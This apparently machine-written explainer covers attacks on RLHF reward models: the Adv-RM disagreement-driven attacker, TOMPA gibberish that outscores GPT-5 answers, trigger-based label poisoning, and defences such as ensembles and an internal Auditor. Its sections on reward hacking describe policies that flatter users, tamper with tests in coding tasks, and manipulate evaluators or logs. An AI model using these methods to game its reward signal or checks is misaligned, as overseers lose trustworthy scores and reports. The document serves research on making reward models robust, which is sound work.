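# Adversarial attacks on reward models, and whether they get past cultural alignment layers

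## How reward models work, how they are exploited, and what a cultural layer adds

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which predicts how much people would approve of the answer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, use that number where human judgement would be too slow or expensive. They use it to train the language model and to choose between several answers that the language model has already written. Both practices belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and a language model then learns from the reward model. Researchers call the language model in RLHF the policy.

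A reward model's predictions are sometimes wrong. An adversarial attack on a reward model is a deliberate search for answers that score far above their real quality or safety, though ordinary training can produce similar answers without an attacker. Many of these answers are just padded, off-topic or even gibberish. Some are harmful, which is more serious if the developer relied on the score to keep harmful answers out. A developer who serves a particular community may also add a component on top of general safety training to make answers fit local norms or laws. Whether an answer that the reward model overrated would also get past that component depends on how both of them evaluate answers.

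### From comparisons to a number

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Developers start from a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs one number as the score. In the version that *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes, the model assigns this score at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the text.

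The pairs contain choices and no numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the probability that a person chooses A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. The reward model therefore predicts that about 88 people in 100 would choose A. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5.

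Training then compares these predictions with the labels by computing a loss, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for a single pair as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the human choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.88, or 0.13. If the annotator chose B, to which the model assigned a probability of 0.12, the loss is 2.13.

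The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 100 give the same 0.88. A score therefore has no natural zero, and no level above which an answer counts as safe. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI set a zero for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, by shifting the scores so that answers written by human labellers averaged 0.

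The labels also leave out how much better the preferred answer was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, reports that developers mostly reduce finer ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". Llama 2's developers included the size of the preference in the loss, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements. Leaving it out is a problem for safety because an answer rejected for a clumsy sentence gets the same label as one rejected for dangerous advice.

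### Training a policy on the score

In training, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become likelier. With nothing to hold it back, this would push the policy towards whatever text scores highest, however odd. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the training maximises

average score − β × KL(policy, starting model).

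KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* explains that one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are unreliable on text that is very different from its training data.

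In the policy that maximises this quantity, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this formula. Suppose that one answer in 100 from the starting model is a bad one that the reward model overrates by 5 points, and that all the other answers score alike. With β at 5, the share of the bad answer rises from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent. With β at 1, it rises to 60 per cent. The reward model's error is the same in both cases, but the optimisation is stronger when β is lower. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that errors that look minor while developers are fitting the reward model can grow large once a policy trains against it.

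### Selecting the best of N

The other use, best-of-N selection, leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This usually helps, since the best of 16 answers tends to be better than a single answer.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers also magnifies rare errors. Suppose that 1 answer in 100 is bad but still outscores every honest answer, and that the answers are independent draws. The chance that a set of 16 answers contains at least one such answer is 1 − 0.99^16, or 15 per cent, and for 64 answers it is 47 per cent. Whenever a set contains such an answer, one is selected. Aouad and colleagues used 8,192 candidates per prompt in their experiments. At that number, even an error that affects one answer in 10,000 would be present 56 per cent of the time.

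The true figures will differ because real candidates from one model resemble one another and an overrated answer does not always come first. But it is hard to avoid the general effect, which is that picking the highest-scoring answer favors answers the scorer overrates. A scorer that is right 99 times out of 100 on randomly picked answers will therefore be wrong more often about the answers it ranks first.

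KL divergence gives little warning of this. The standard formula for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.2 for N = 64. Even a policy that gave the bad answer every time would have a divergence of only log 100, or 4.6, from its starting point. The divergence measures how far the policy has moved, so a shift towards a rare bad answer raises it exactly as much as a shift towards an equally rare good one.

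### Overoptimisation

Developers had often seen that too much training or selection against a reward model makes answers worse, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 or fewer of those labels, then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies by reinforcement learning or best-of-N. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, which the researchers call overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL distance, the gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where a and b are constants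 fitted for each set-up. The best-of-N curve therefore peaks at d = a/2b, and larger proxies had a smaller b, so the fall came later. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and gave no better gold score at a given KL distance, although the researchers suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings. They also did not expect their curves to cover a policy that actively manipulates its scorer, because their models were too weak to do so.

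More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Even when they used the gold scores to choose the best N for each proxy, the largest achievable gain grew linearly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a five-hundredfold increase, raises that square root by about 40 per cent. For the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fits about as well, so the exact curve is somewhat uncertain, but returns diminish steeply either way. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this relationship with human preferences instead of a gold model.

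### What can be manipulated

The exploits that researchers have described differ in what somebody, or some process, manipulates.

The most direct attack changes only the text being scored, leaving the reward model and its data intact. Bukharin and colleagues trained a second language model to write poor answers that a target reward model scores highly, using disagreement between reward models to find them. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the text be readable, and its attack requires only the target's scores. The two groups' attack success rates are not comparable. Bukharin and colleagues count a success when the reward model ranks a pair of answers in the opposite order to a trusted judge, while Zhang, Huo and colleagues count one when a response outscores a reference answer from GPT-5 to the same prompt.

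Training a policy can also expose a reward model's errors, without any outside attacker. The policy produces varied text, and the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, including text that scores well by mistake. This is called reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" as the true value of an answer minus its score, and reward hacking as training that systematically shifts probability towards answers that maximise the score while their true value falls. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists known symptoms, including overlong answers, flattery of the user, and exploits in programming tasks. Wang and colleagues sort such behaviour by depth, from inflating surface features such as length or politeness, to fabricating reasoning that leads to an acceptable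 final answer, to manipulating the evaluator's own biases, and finally to interfering with the tests, logs or tools that anybody could use to check the work. They expect policies to move towards the deeper levels as they grow more capable, but this is a hypothesis and is so far less well established than the individual cases.

Poisoning enters earlier, through the reward model's training data. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns what people want from preference pairs, so swapped labels teach it the wrong preference. Random errors do less damage than one might expect, because they push in different directions and partly cancel. When Aouad and colleagues added noise to their labelling, 33.6 per cent of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless version, yet the gain from optimisation still grew with the amount of data along much the same curve. An attacker can avoid this cancellation by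 swapping labels only on pairs that share a feature, such as a particular phrase, which then becomes a trigger for the wrong preference. Swapped labels also have more effect on training when the model already favours the correct order. If it gives that order a probability of 88 per cent, a swapped pair pulls on the score difference about seven times as hard as a correctly labelled one.

Another weakness is that a reward model can reward surface cues as if they were quality. Gao and colleagues explain that if the longer answer was the better one throughout the training pairs, the model can learn that longer is better and keep applying that rule at lengths where extra words add nothing. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on repairing reward models, lists such cues, many of them from law: invented cases, empty Latin maxims, real citations that do not support the claim, and disclaimers in place of answers.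 Outside law, it lists fluent but wrong answers. The other routes can use these cues. An attacker can search for one, a policy can drift into using one, and poisoning plants a new one.

The danger continues after training. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* that an attacker can estimate a reward signal from an aligned model and use it against that model.

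Besides applying the KL penalty, developers use larger reward models or groups of them, correct for known artefacts such as length, and retrain on adversarial examples from attacks. These defences are meant to make the score itself more accurate. Another approach is to add a component that evaluates the answer by a different standard.

### What a cultural alignment layer is

A cultural alignment layer here means any component that a developer adds to general safety training so that answers fit the norms or laws of a particular community. It may be a set of preference pairs from that community, a separate scorer, a module inside the model or a filter on its output. The phrase is not an established technical term. Researchers use "cultural alignment" to mean a goal rather than a part of the system.

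In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a policy write 16 candidate answers to each prompt in a set of multilingual cultural tests, then kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. They repeated this with 20 reward models to see which ones led to better results. A developer could put the best of these reward models behind an assistant for users in Thailand. General safety training would already have taught the policy to refuse dangerous requests, and the reward model would act as the cultural layer by picking, from 16 acceptable-looking answers, the one that best suits a Thai reader.

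Described this way, the layer is another reward model with another best-of-N step, so the same arithmetic applies. If it misjudges 1 candidate in 100, 15 per cent of sets of 16 will contain a misjudged candidate. It can also be attacked at the same points, from the text it scores to the pairs it was trained on. Some cultural scorers are generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement instead of returning only a number. The mechanics differ, but a policy can still learn to produce text that these models judge favourably.

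A cultural layer mainly scores whether an answer fits the culture, while general safety training is about whether it does harm. The two overlap, and the benchmark built by Zhang, Chen and colleagues covers safety as well as common knowledge, values and language. But an answer can be harmful and still fit the culture's idiom and manners, and a scorer whose training pairs differ only in fit has not been trained to tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

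An attack that gets high scores for gibberish shows that the reward model misjudges quality, but not that it would give harmful advice a high score. Showing that requires a test that includes harmful advice. Harmful advice that does score well may still fail a cultural check if the check is a separate scorer that makes different mistakes. If every scorer passes the same harmful answers as safe, the system has a shared blind spot, and adding the second scorer helps little, however the developer combines the two.

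## An attacker trained to write readable answers that fool reward models

Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia and the Georgia Institute of Technology developed Adv-RM, an attack that trains a language model, the attacker, to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model, here called the comparison model, scores very low. The low score serves as a sign that the target overrates the answer, since an automated search tries thousands of answers, too many for people to judge. The attacker's answers stay within natural language, unlike those of the gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues.

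### Why disagreement is a sign of error

Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs will rank answers that resemble those pairs in roughly the same order, because both were trained to match the same labels. The labels do little to constrain how either model scores very different text, so their scores for such text can diverge.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this drift in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from the familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points at the largest size. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 candidate answers, they disagreed more than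 half the time. They agreed even less after a policy had trained against one of them.

If two reward models score an answer very differently, at least one score is wrong, but not necessarily the higher one. Bukharin and colleagues argue that a large disagreement suggests the answer is far from the training data, and that such answers are likely to be poor because they have little in common with the expert answers in that data. This argument only shows what is likely, so they also checked the attacker's answers against independent judges.

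### The attacker's objective

For each answer it writes, the attacker receives a reward of

target score − λ × comparison score, if the target score is above a threshold,

target score − C, if it is not.

Bukharin and colleagues first rescale both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to make them comparable. The threshold is the average score the target gives an ordinary model's answers to the same prompt. C is a constant chosen so that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it.

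The attacker's reward weights the comparison model's score by λ because a gap between the two scores can be harmless. Suppose the target scores one answer at 4 and the comparison model scores it at 1. Both scores are above average, so the answer is probably decent. Another answer gets 1 from the target and −2 from the comparison model, which is also a gap of 3, but this answer is much more likely to be bad. With λ at 10, the decent answer gives the attacker a reward of 4 − 10 = −6, and the suspicious one gives 1 + 20 = 21. At the values the researchers tried (8, 10 and 12), lowering the comparison score by a point increases the reward far more than raising the target's score by a point.

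### One round of attack and retraining

The attacker starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. It writes four answers to each prompt, both reward models score them, and the formula turns each pair of scores into a reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm called RLOO then compares each answer's reward with the average of the other three and makes the higher-reward answers more likely. Over many prompts, the attacker shifts towards writing text on which the two models' scores differ in the direction the formula rewards.

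The researchers keep an answer that the attacker writes during training only if the target scores it above the threshold and the disagreement over it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. If disagreement followed a normal distribution, about one ordinary answer in 40 would pass the disagreement test.

Each surviving answer becomes the rejected half of a new preference pair. For the chosen half, the researchers take an ordinary answer to the same prompt, one that the target reward model scores above average. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. The next round attacks the new model. No person labels the new pairs, which saves money but relies on the attacker's answers being worse than the ordinary ones.

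### How often the attack succeeds

Bukharin and colleagues first tested Adv-RM in a synthetic setting like that of Gao and colleagues. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the target and comparison models had 8 billion each. The two smaller models differed only in the order of their training data. By the paper's standard definition, an attack succeeded when the target and the gold model ranked a pair of answers in opposite orders.

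Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Plain overoptimisation, which trains a policy against the target for three times the useful number of steps, succeeded on 7.6 per cent. TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded on 18.8 per cent.

Two similar answers can meet the standard definition by chance, so the researchers also applied a stricter one, which requires the target to score the attacker's answer above average and the gold score to fall more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM still succeeded on every test prompt, while the success rate fell to 1.3 per cent for overoptimisation and zero for TextFooler. The over-optimised policy often wrote good answers with small quirks such as too much formatting, and TextFooler's synonym swaps rarely ruin an answer.

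The researchers also removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. On the training prompts, under the strict definition, the full attack succeeded 93 per cent of the time. It succeeded 73 per cent of the time without the filter and 16 per cent without the unequal weighting, and it never succeeded without the threshold. Disagreement alone is therefore a fairly weak guide to bad answers, and the attack depends on a particular kind of disagreement.

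The harder test used three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B comes from the Chinese company Skywork, and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward come from Nvidia. No gold model exists for these three, so four human annotators and two large language models judged the answers. The annotators assessed 50 samples for each method without knowing which attack had produced them.

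| Target | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The paper reports a success rate of over 80 per cent against all three reward models. Human judgement roughly supports this, at 79 per cent with a standard error of nearly 6 points. With Llama 405B as the judge, however, the rate against Llama-Nemotron 70B was only 24 per cent. Bukharin and colleagues point out that adversarial answers may fool the language models used as judges too, and the much higher human figure supports them in this case. The human annotators also found that TextFooler and overoptimisation succeeded only 13 to 24 per cent of the time, so the advantage over older methods does not depend on the choice of language-model judge.

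### The flaws it found

Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B could reward long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron 340B could reward answers without punctuation. A developer probably wouldn't look for any of these flaws.

The attacks rarely worked on other models. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer involving the Skywork attacks and none between the two Nemotron models. The design of the attack explains part of this. Llama-Nemotron 70B was the comparison model in the attack on Nemotron 340B, so the attacker had learned to write answers that the 70B model scores low. The results therefore don't show whether a different scorer would catch answers the target overrates when those answers weren't selected to score low on it.

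The attacker also selected for low quality, not for harm. Its objective doesn't measure danger, the annotators judged which answer was better, and the published examples show flaws such as missing full stops. The method might find harmful text if the comparison model penalised harm much more heavily than the target did, but Bukharin and colleagues report no test of that.

### Disagreement as a defence

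If disagreement among reward models exposes errors, a developer might lower the score of any answer the models disagree on. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble, or group, of reward models: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and taking the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

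Suppose four of five models correctly score a bad answer at 0 and the fifth wrongly gives it 3. Taking the mean gives 0.6, so the error still raises the answer's score. Taking the lowest score gives 0. Subtracting 0.5 times the variance of 1.44 from the mean gives 0.6 − 0.72 = −0.12. But if all five models give the bad answer 3, the variance is zero and all three methods return 3.

Coste and colleagues had encouraging results with ensembles of reward models. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement, and selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation in these tests, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single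 reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after testing ensembles on human preference data. Ensembles helped, especially when their members had different pretraining. In best-of-N selection for summaries, answers chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting model's 90 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent for a single reward model. But all the members shared certain errors. When a policy was trained for helpfulness against an ensemble, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50 per cent, from about 8 per cent in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, and training for factual accuracy removed many of the numbers from them. All members had learned to reward the same features and kept rewarding them far outside the training data, so there was little disagreement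 to penalise.

Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement between two reward models was a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. In the synthetic setting, the correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 for the ordinary model's answers. For the attacker's answers it was −0.70, so more disagreement usually meant lower quality. The target's scores were similar in both groups, so the difference did not come from the target rating one group higher.

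A straight-line relationship accounts for 0.25 per cent of the variation for ordinary answers and 49 per cent for the attacker's, figures found by squaring the correlations. For ordinary answers, small disagreements between similar models are mostly noise. Some of the stronger correlation for the attacker's answers follows from how the attack works. The attacker keeps the target's score high, so a large gap means a low comparison score, and the comparison model is usually a reasonable judge of quality.

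Penalizing disagreement between reward models during ordinary training lowers the scores of many good answers more or less at random. The penalty helps only once a policy has moved far enough for disagreement to be large, and even then it misses errors that all the models share. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that it is better to use disagreement to search for bad answers, which can then be added to the training data.

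### What retraining achieves

Retraining the reward model on the attacker's answers made later policy training more stable. With real preference data, policies trained against the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one (the paper's introduction gives three times). In the synthetic setting, the best gold score rose only slightly, and the main gain was that the score did not fall afterwards.

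Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, rising from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent. On the benchmark's safety questions it fell from 85.4 to 85.1 per cent, so the retrained model showed no sign of having become better at telling safe answers from unsafe ones. The full procedure took 672 hours on A100 graphics processors, compared with 224 for standard RLHF.

Policies did best with around 1,000 added adversarial pairs and got worse with more. The researchers think this is probably because the attacker's answers resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. Wrong labels could also be a problem. Human annotators agreed that the attacker's answer was worse in only 79 per cent of the pairs for Nemotron 340B. If a new training set had the same error rate, about one pair in five would train the reward model on a preference that people do not hold or feel only weakly.

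Bukharin and colleagues report that their attack no longer succeeds after two rounds. This is good evidence that the reward model has unlearned the flaws this attacker can find, but much weaker evidence about other attacks. The researchers acknowledge that the attacker can also fail because the target and the comparison model are wrong about the same answers.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, note that nobody had tested Adv-RM's retrained models against standard attacks. They did not run that test either, but they examined whether other forms of adversarial training carry over from one attack to another. Their reward models had 3 billion parameters. In three of the attacks, a program edited a rejected answer up to 512 times and succeeded if that answer then scored higher than the chosen one. The edits were simple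 changes to letters and words, token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients, or plausible word swaps proposed by a language model. A fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into the chosen answer and succeeded if the score rose at all.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.3% |
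| Against gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| Against inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined methods | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against gradient-guided swaps also helped against simple edits, but it hardly reduced the success rate of plausible word swaps or inserted sentences. Even after the combined training, plausible word swaps succeeded 97 per cent of the time, though the average number of edits they needed rose from 49 to 83. These success rates are high partly because the attacker has so many attempts. A reward model that resists one kind of search can still be vulnerable to another, and Adv-RM's two rounds of retraining used only one kind.

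### Auditing the reward model from the inside

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* describes a related weakness in models that check reasoning step by step. A checker trained on a fixed set of mistakes tends to miss newer or subtler ones. Retraining on a fixed set of attacks has the same problem, because the policy keeps changing after the reward model stops learning.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* proposes a check that runs throughout policy training. It leaves the reward model unchanged and trains two other models. The Hacker is a language model trained to write answers that the reward model overrates. The Auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before the final score, and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. The Hacker gets a higher reward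 when its answer scores well and the Auditor rates it as likely genuine, so each has to adapt to the other.

The researchers need examples of exploits to train the Auditor, but a Hacker answer may score highly because it is good. They therefore look at the direction in which the activations move from the rejected answer to the preferred one in each training pair. A Hacker answer counts as a likely exploit if it outscores the preferred answer but its activations point in a different direction. The method doesn't use a comparison model, so it can flag an answer even when every available reward model would overrate it.

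During policy training, the Auditor's estimate A then scales the reward:

adjusted score = score × A^γ.

The researchers set γ to 2 or 3, depending on the task. In a test on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, the average raw scores were almost the same, at 0.91 and 0.89, but the Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ at 2, an answer with an estimate of 0.89 keeps 79 per cent of its score, and one at 0.21 keeps about 4 per cent. The formula only works for positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

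The paper compares the Auditor directly with Adv-RM. One test measured sycophancy, defined here as giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate in Llama-3.1-8B from 34.1 to 67.6 per cent. The rate was 49.8 per cent with an ensemble, 47.6 per cent with Adv-RM and 36.4 per cent with the Auditor. In programming tasks, where a policy can cheat by tampering with the tests, the cheating rate was 56.9 per cent under ordinary training, 36.4 per cent with Adv-RM and 18.4 per cent with the Auditor. The researchers' explanation is that flattery looks like a normal answer and reward models trained on the same data tend to overrate it in the same way, so Adv-RM finds little disagreement between them to exploit.

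Better attack data accounts for part of the gain. When the researchers retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers without the Auditor, sycophancy was 43.1 per cent, about midway between the results for Adv-RM and the full method. The method's developers ran these comparisons, and independent tests could narrow the gap.

The Auditor is also less reliable on exploits it wasn't trained to detect. An Auditor trained on flattery detected padded answers fairly well, and vice versa, but transfer to or from cheating in code was little better than chance. The Auditor also needs access to the reward model's internals, which a company that rents the model from another may not have. Because it relies on the preference data to determine what a genuine answer looks like, it may pass an answer whose high score comes from a mistake in that data.

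## Meaningless text that outscores good answers

Adv-RM's attacker writes natural language, so it can only find the errors a reward model makes on natural language. Zhang and colleagues designed the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA) to search the much larger space of meaningless text. They found gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scores far above answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.

### How a fixed remapping leaves language behind

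A language model outputs a sequence of numbers called token IDs, which a tokenizer converts into text. Reinforcement learning strengthens only outputs that the model already produces occasionally. A chat model almost never produces gibberish, so training it directly against a reward model mostly explores readable answers.

TOMPA lets the attacker write as usual but changes how its token IDs turn into text. A fixed table replaces each token with another. If the table turns "dog" into a bracket, every "dog" in every answer becomes that bracket. Each fluent paragraph comes out as a different jumble, so the attacker can explore gibberish just by varying what it writes.

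Zhang and colleagues tried two tables. In the first, which they call identity token mapping, the IDs stay the same but the tokenizer changes. The chat model Qwen3-8B writes the answer, and the tokenizer of a Llama-based reward model decodes it. Any ID too large for the Llama vocabulary becomes the largest valid one. For the second table, they randomly shuffle the vocabulary once, leaving only special control tokens in place. The attacker here, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has the same tokenizer as the reward model. The shuffle is one-to-one, so it mainly changes which sequences are easy for the attacker to write.

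### Why the score is enough

At each training step, the attacker writes eight answers to a prompt, the table scrambles them, and the reward model scores the scrambled text together with the original prompt. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to the one in Adv-RM, then makes the attacker more likely to write the unscrambled tokens that led to higher scores. This update uses the gradients of the attacker's probabilities, which whoever runs the attack already has, and needs only a score for each scrambled answer from the reward model.

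Other searches for high-scoring nonsense need more access to the reward model. *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a study of models that grade mathematical reasoning step by step, uses the grader's gradients to find nonsense tokens. The paper's reinforcement learning attack needs only scores, but it produces natural text. TOMPA finds nonsense from scores alone, but one pass through its 10,000 training prompts, with eight answers each, takes 80,000 scores.

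### The results

The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The 100 test prompts came from NoveltyBench and include factual questions, creative writing and matters of opinion. The attacker wrote eight answers of up to 2,048 tokens to each test prompt. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ranked first among more than 100 reward models. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on a related model built on Qwen3-8B, swapping the two attackers. The success rate is the share of answers that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

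| Text scored | Llama target: mean score | Llama target: success | Qwen target: mean score | Qwen target: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, identity mapping | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, random permutation | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

With random permutation, the gibberish outscores GPT-5's answers on the Llama target by an average of 26.3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that large means odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. The gibberish also scored consistently high, with the lowest of the eight scores for each prompt averaging 42.78 and the highest 44.54.

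The published examples mix punctuation and fragments of several languages with names from programming libraries, many of them repeated. One was a response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. It contained no story and scored 43.75, while GPT-5's answer scored 30.63.

On the Qwen target, 57 of the 800 random-permutation answers failed to beat GPT-5. All eight answers failed on six of the 100 prompts, which accounts for 48 of those failures. The attack's scores vary little between answers to the same prompt, so the outcome probably depends mostly on how highly the reward model rates GPT-5's answer. One of GPT-5's answers scored 18.50, well above the attack's average of 14.81. Extra attempts on such a prompt would probably help little.

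Zhang and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each reward model, so the results show that both models have this weakness, but not that the same gibberish would outscore good answers on both.

### Random tokens score badly

Zhang and colleagues drew sequences of 2,048 tokens at random, and none of them outscored the GPT-5 answer on the Llama target. This suggests that the reward model doesn't simply give high scores to anything unfamiliar.

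They also scored the permuted answers before any training. These averaged −18.15, even lower than random tokens, and only 9 of the 800 succeeded. Training then raised the average by about 62 points. Since the table stayed fixed, the whole improvement came from changes in what the attacker wrote.

However, the successful answers repeat heavily, which random tokens rarely do. A test of length gives some idea of whether repetition alone produces the high scores. Zhang and colleagues cut the identity-mapping answers short at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the remainder. The shortest pieces had negative average scores. Longer ones had modest positive scores, and the average was still only about 7 at 1,792 tokens. Restoring the last 256 tokens raised it above 30. The repetition starts early in the published example, so it doesn't seem to be enough for a high score by itself.

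Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward model scores the pattern highly only when it is long enough. But cutting an answer short also changes its ending, and reward models of this kind usually compute the score at the last token. The attacker received scores only for whole answers during training, so it may have learned an ending that raises the score, and the test can't separate this from an effect of length. A limit of 1,792 tokens would have kept the average score of these answers below that of GPT-5's answers, though an attacker trained under that limit might have found shorter patterns.

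### What a benchmark rank measures

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model has to score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The Llama target scored 84.1 overall and 96.7 on safety. It scored 98.4 on a section that tests whether a model scores on-topic answers above off-topic ones, yet it scores TOMPA's gibberish above a real answer.

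These results are compatible because the benchmark's answers all come from people or from language models writing normally. A high benchmark score means that the reward model usually ranks such answers correctly. It doesn't limit how highly the reward model can rate text unlike anything in the benchmark.

The benchmark is a good guide to how a reward model performs on ordinary text. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 ordinary answers, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the results was 0.87. The benchmark was less useful for predicting how well a policy would do after training. Among reward models suited to the policy, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Some high-scoring reward models helped little because they were built on a different base model from the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that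 benchmark accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

Tamber and colleagues attacked three sizes of Skywork reward model from the same family as TOMPA's targets, including the Llama target. They used the same three editing attacks and definition of success as in the tests on their own reward models. The benchmark scores below come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced these models.

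| Parameters | RewardBench 2 score | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 64.3 | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| 3 billion | 74.7 | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| 8 billion | 84.1 | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% |

The largest model scores almost 20 points higher on the benchmark than the smallest, but the attacks succeed about as often against both. They succeed least often against the mid-sized model. Tamber and colleagues used only prompts on which the reward models had ranked the original answers correctly, so hard questions alone don't explain the failures.

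### Would a KL penalty stop it?

Zhang and colleagues showed in their experiments that strange text does not score well just because it is strange. They did not test whether a KL penalty or a fluency check would stop the attack, or whether the method could produce harmful text.

They turned off the KL penalty while training the attacker. Turning it on would reveal little about ordinary RLHF, because the penalty would keep the attacker's text close to normal writing only before the table scrambles it, regardless of what the reward model saw. Developers need to know whether a policy trained in the usual way, without the table, could end up writing high-scoring gibberish.

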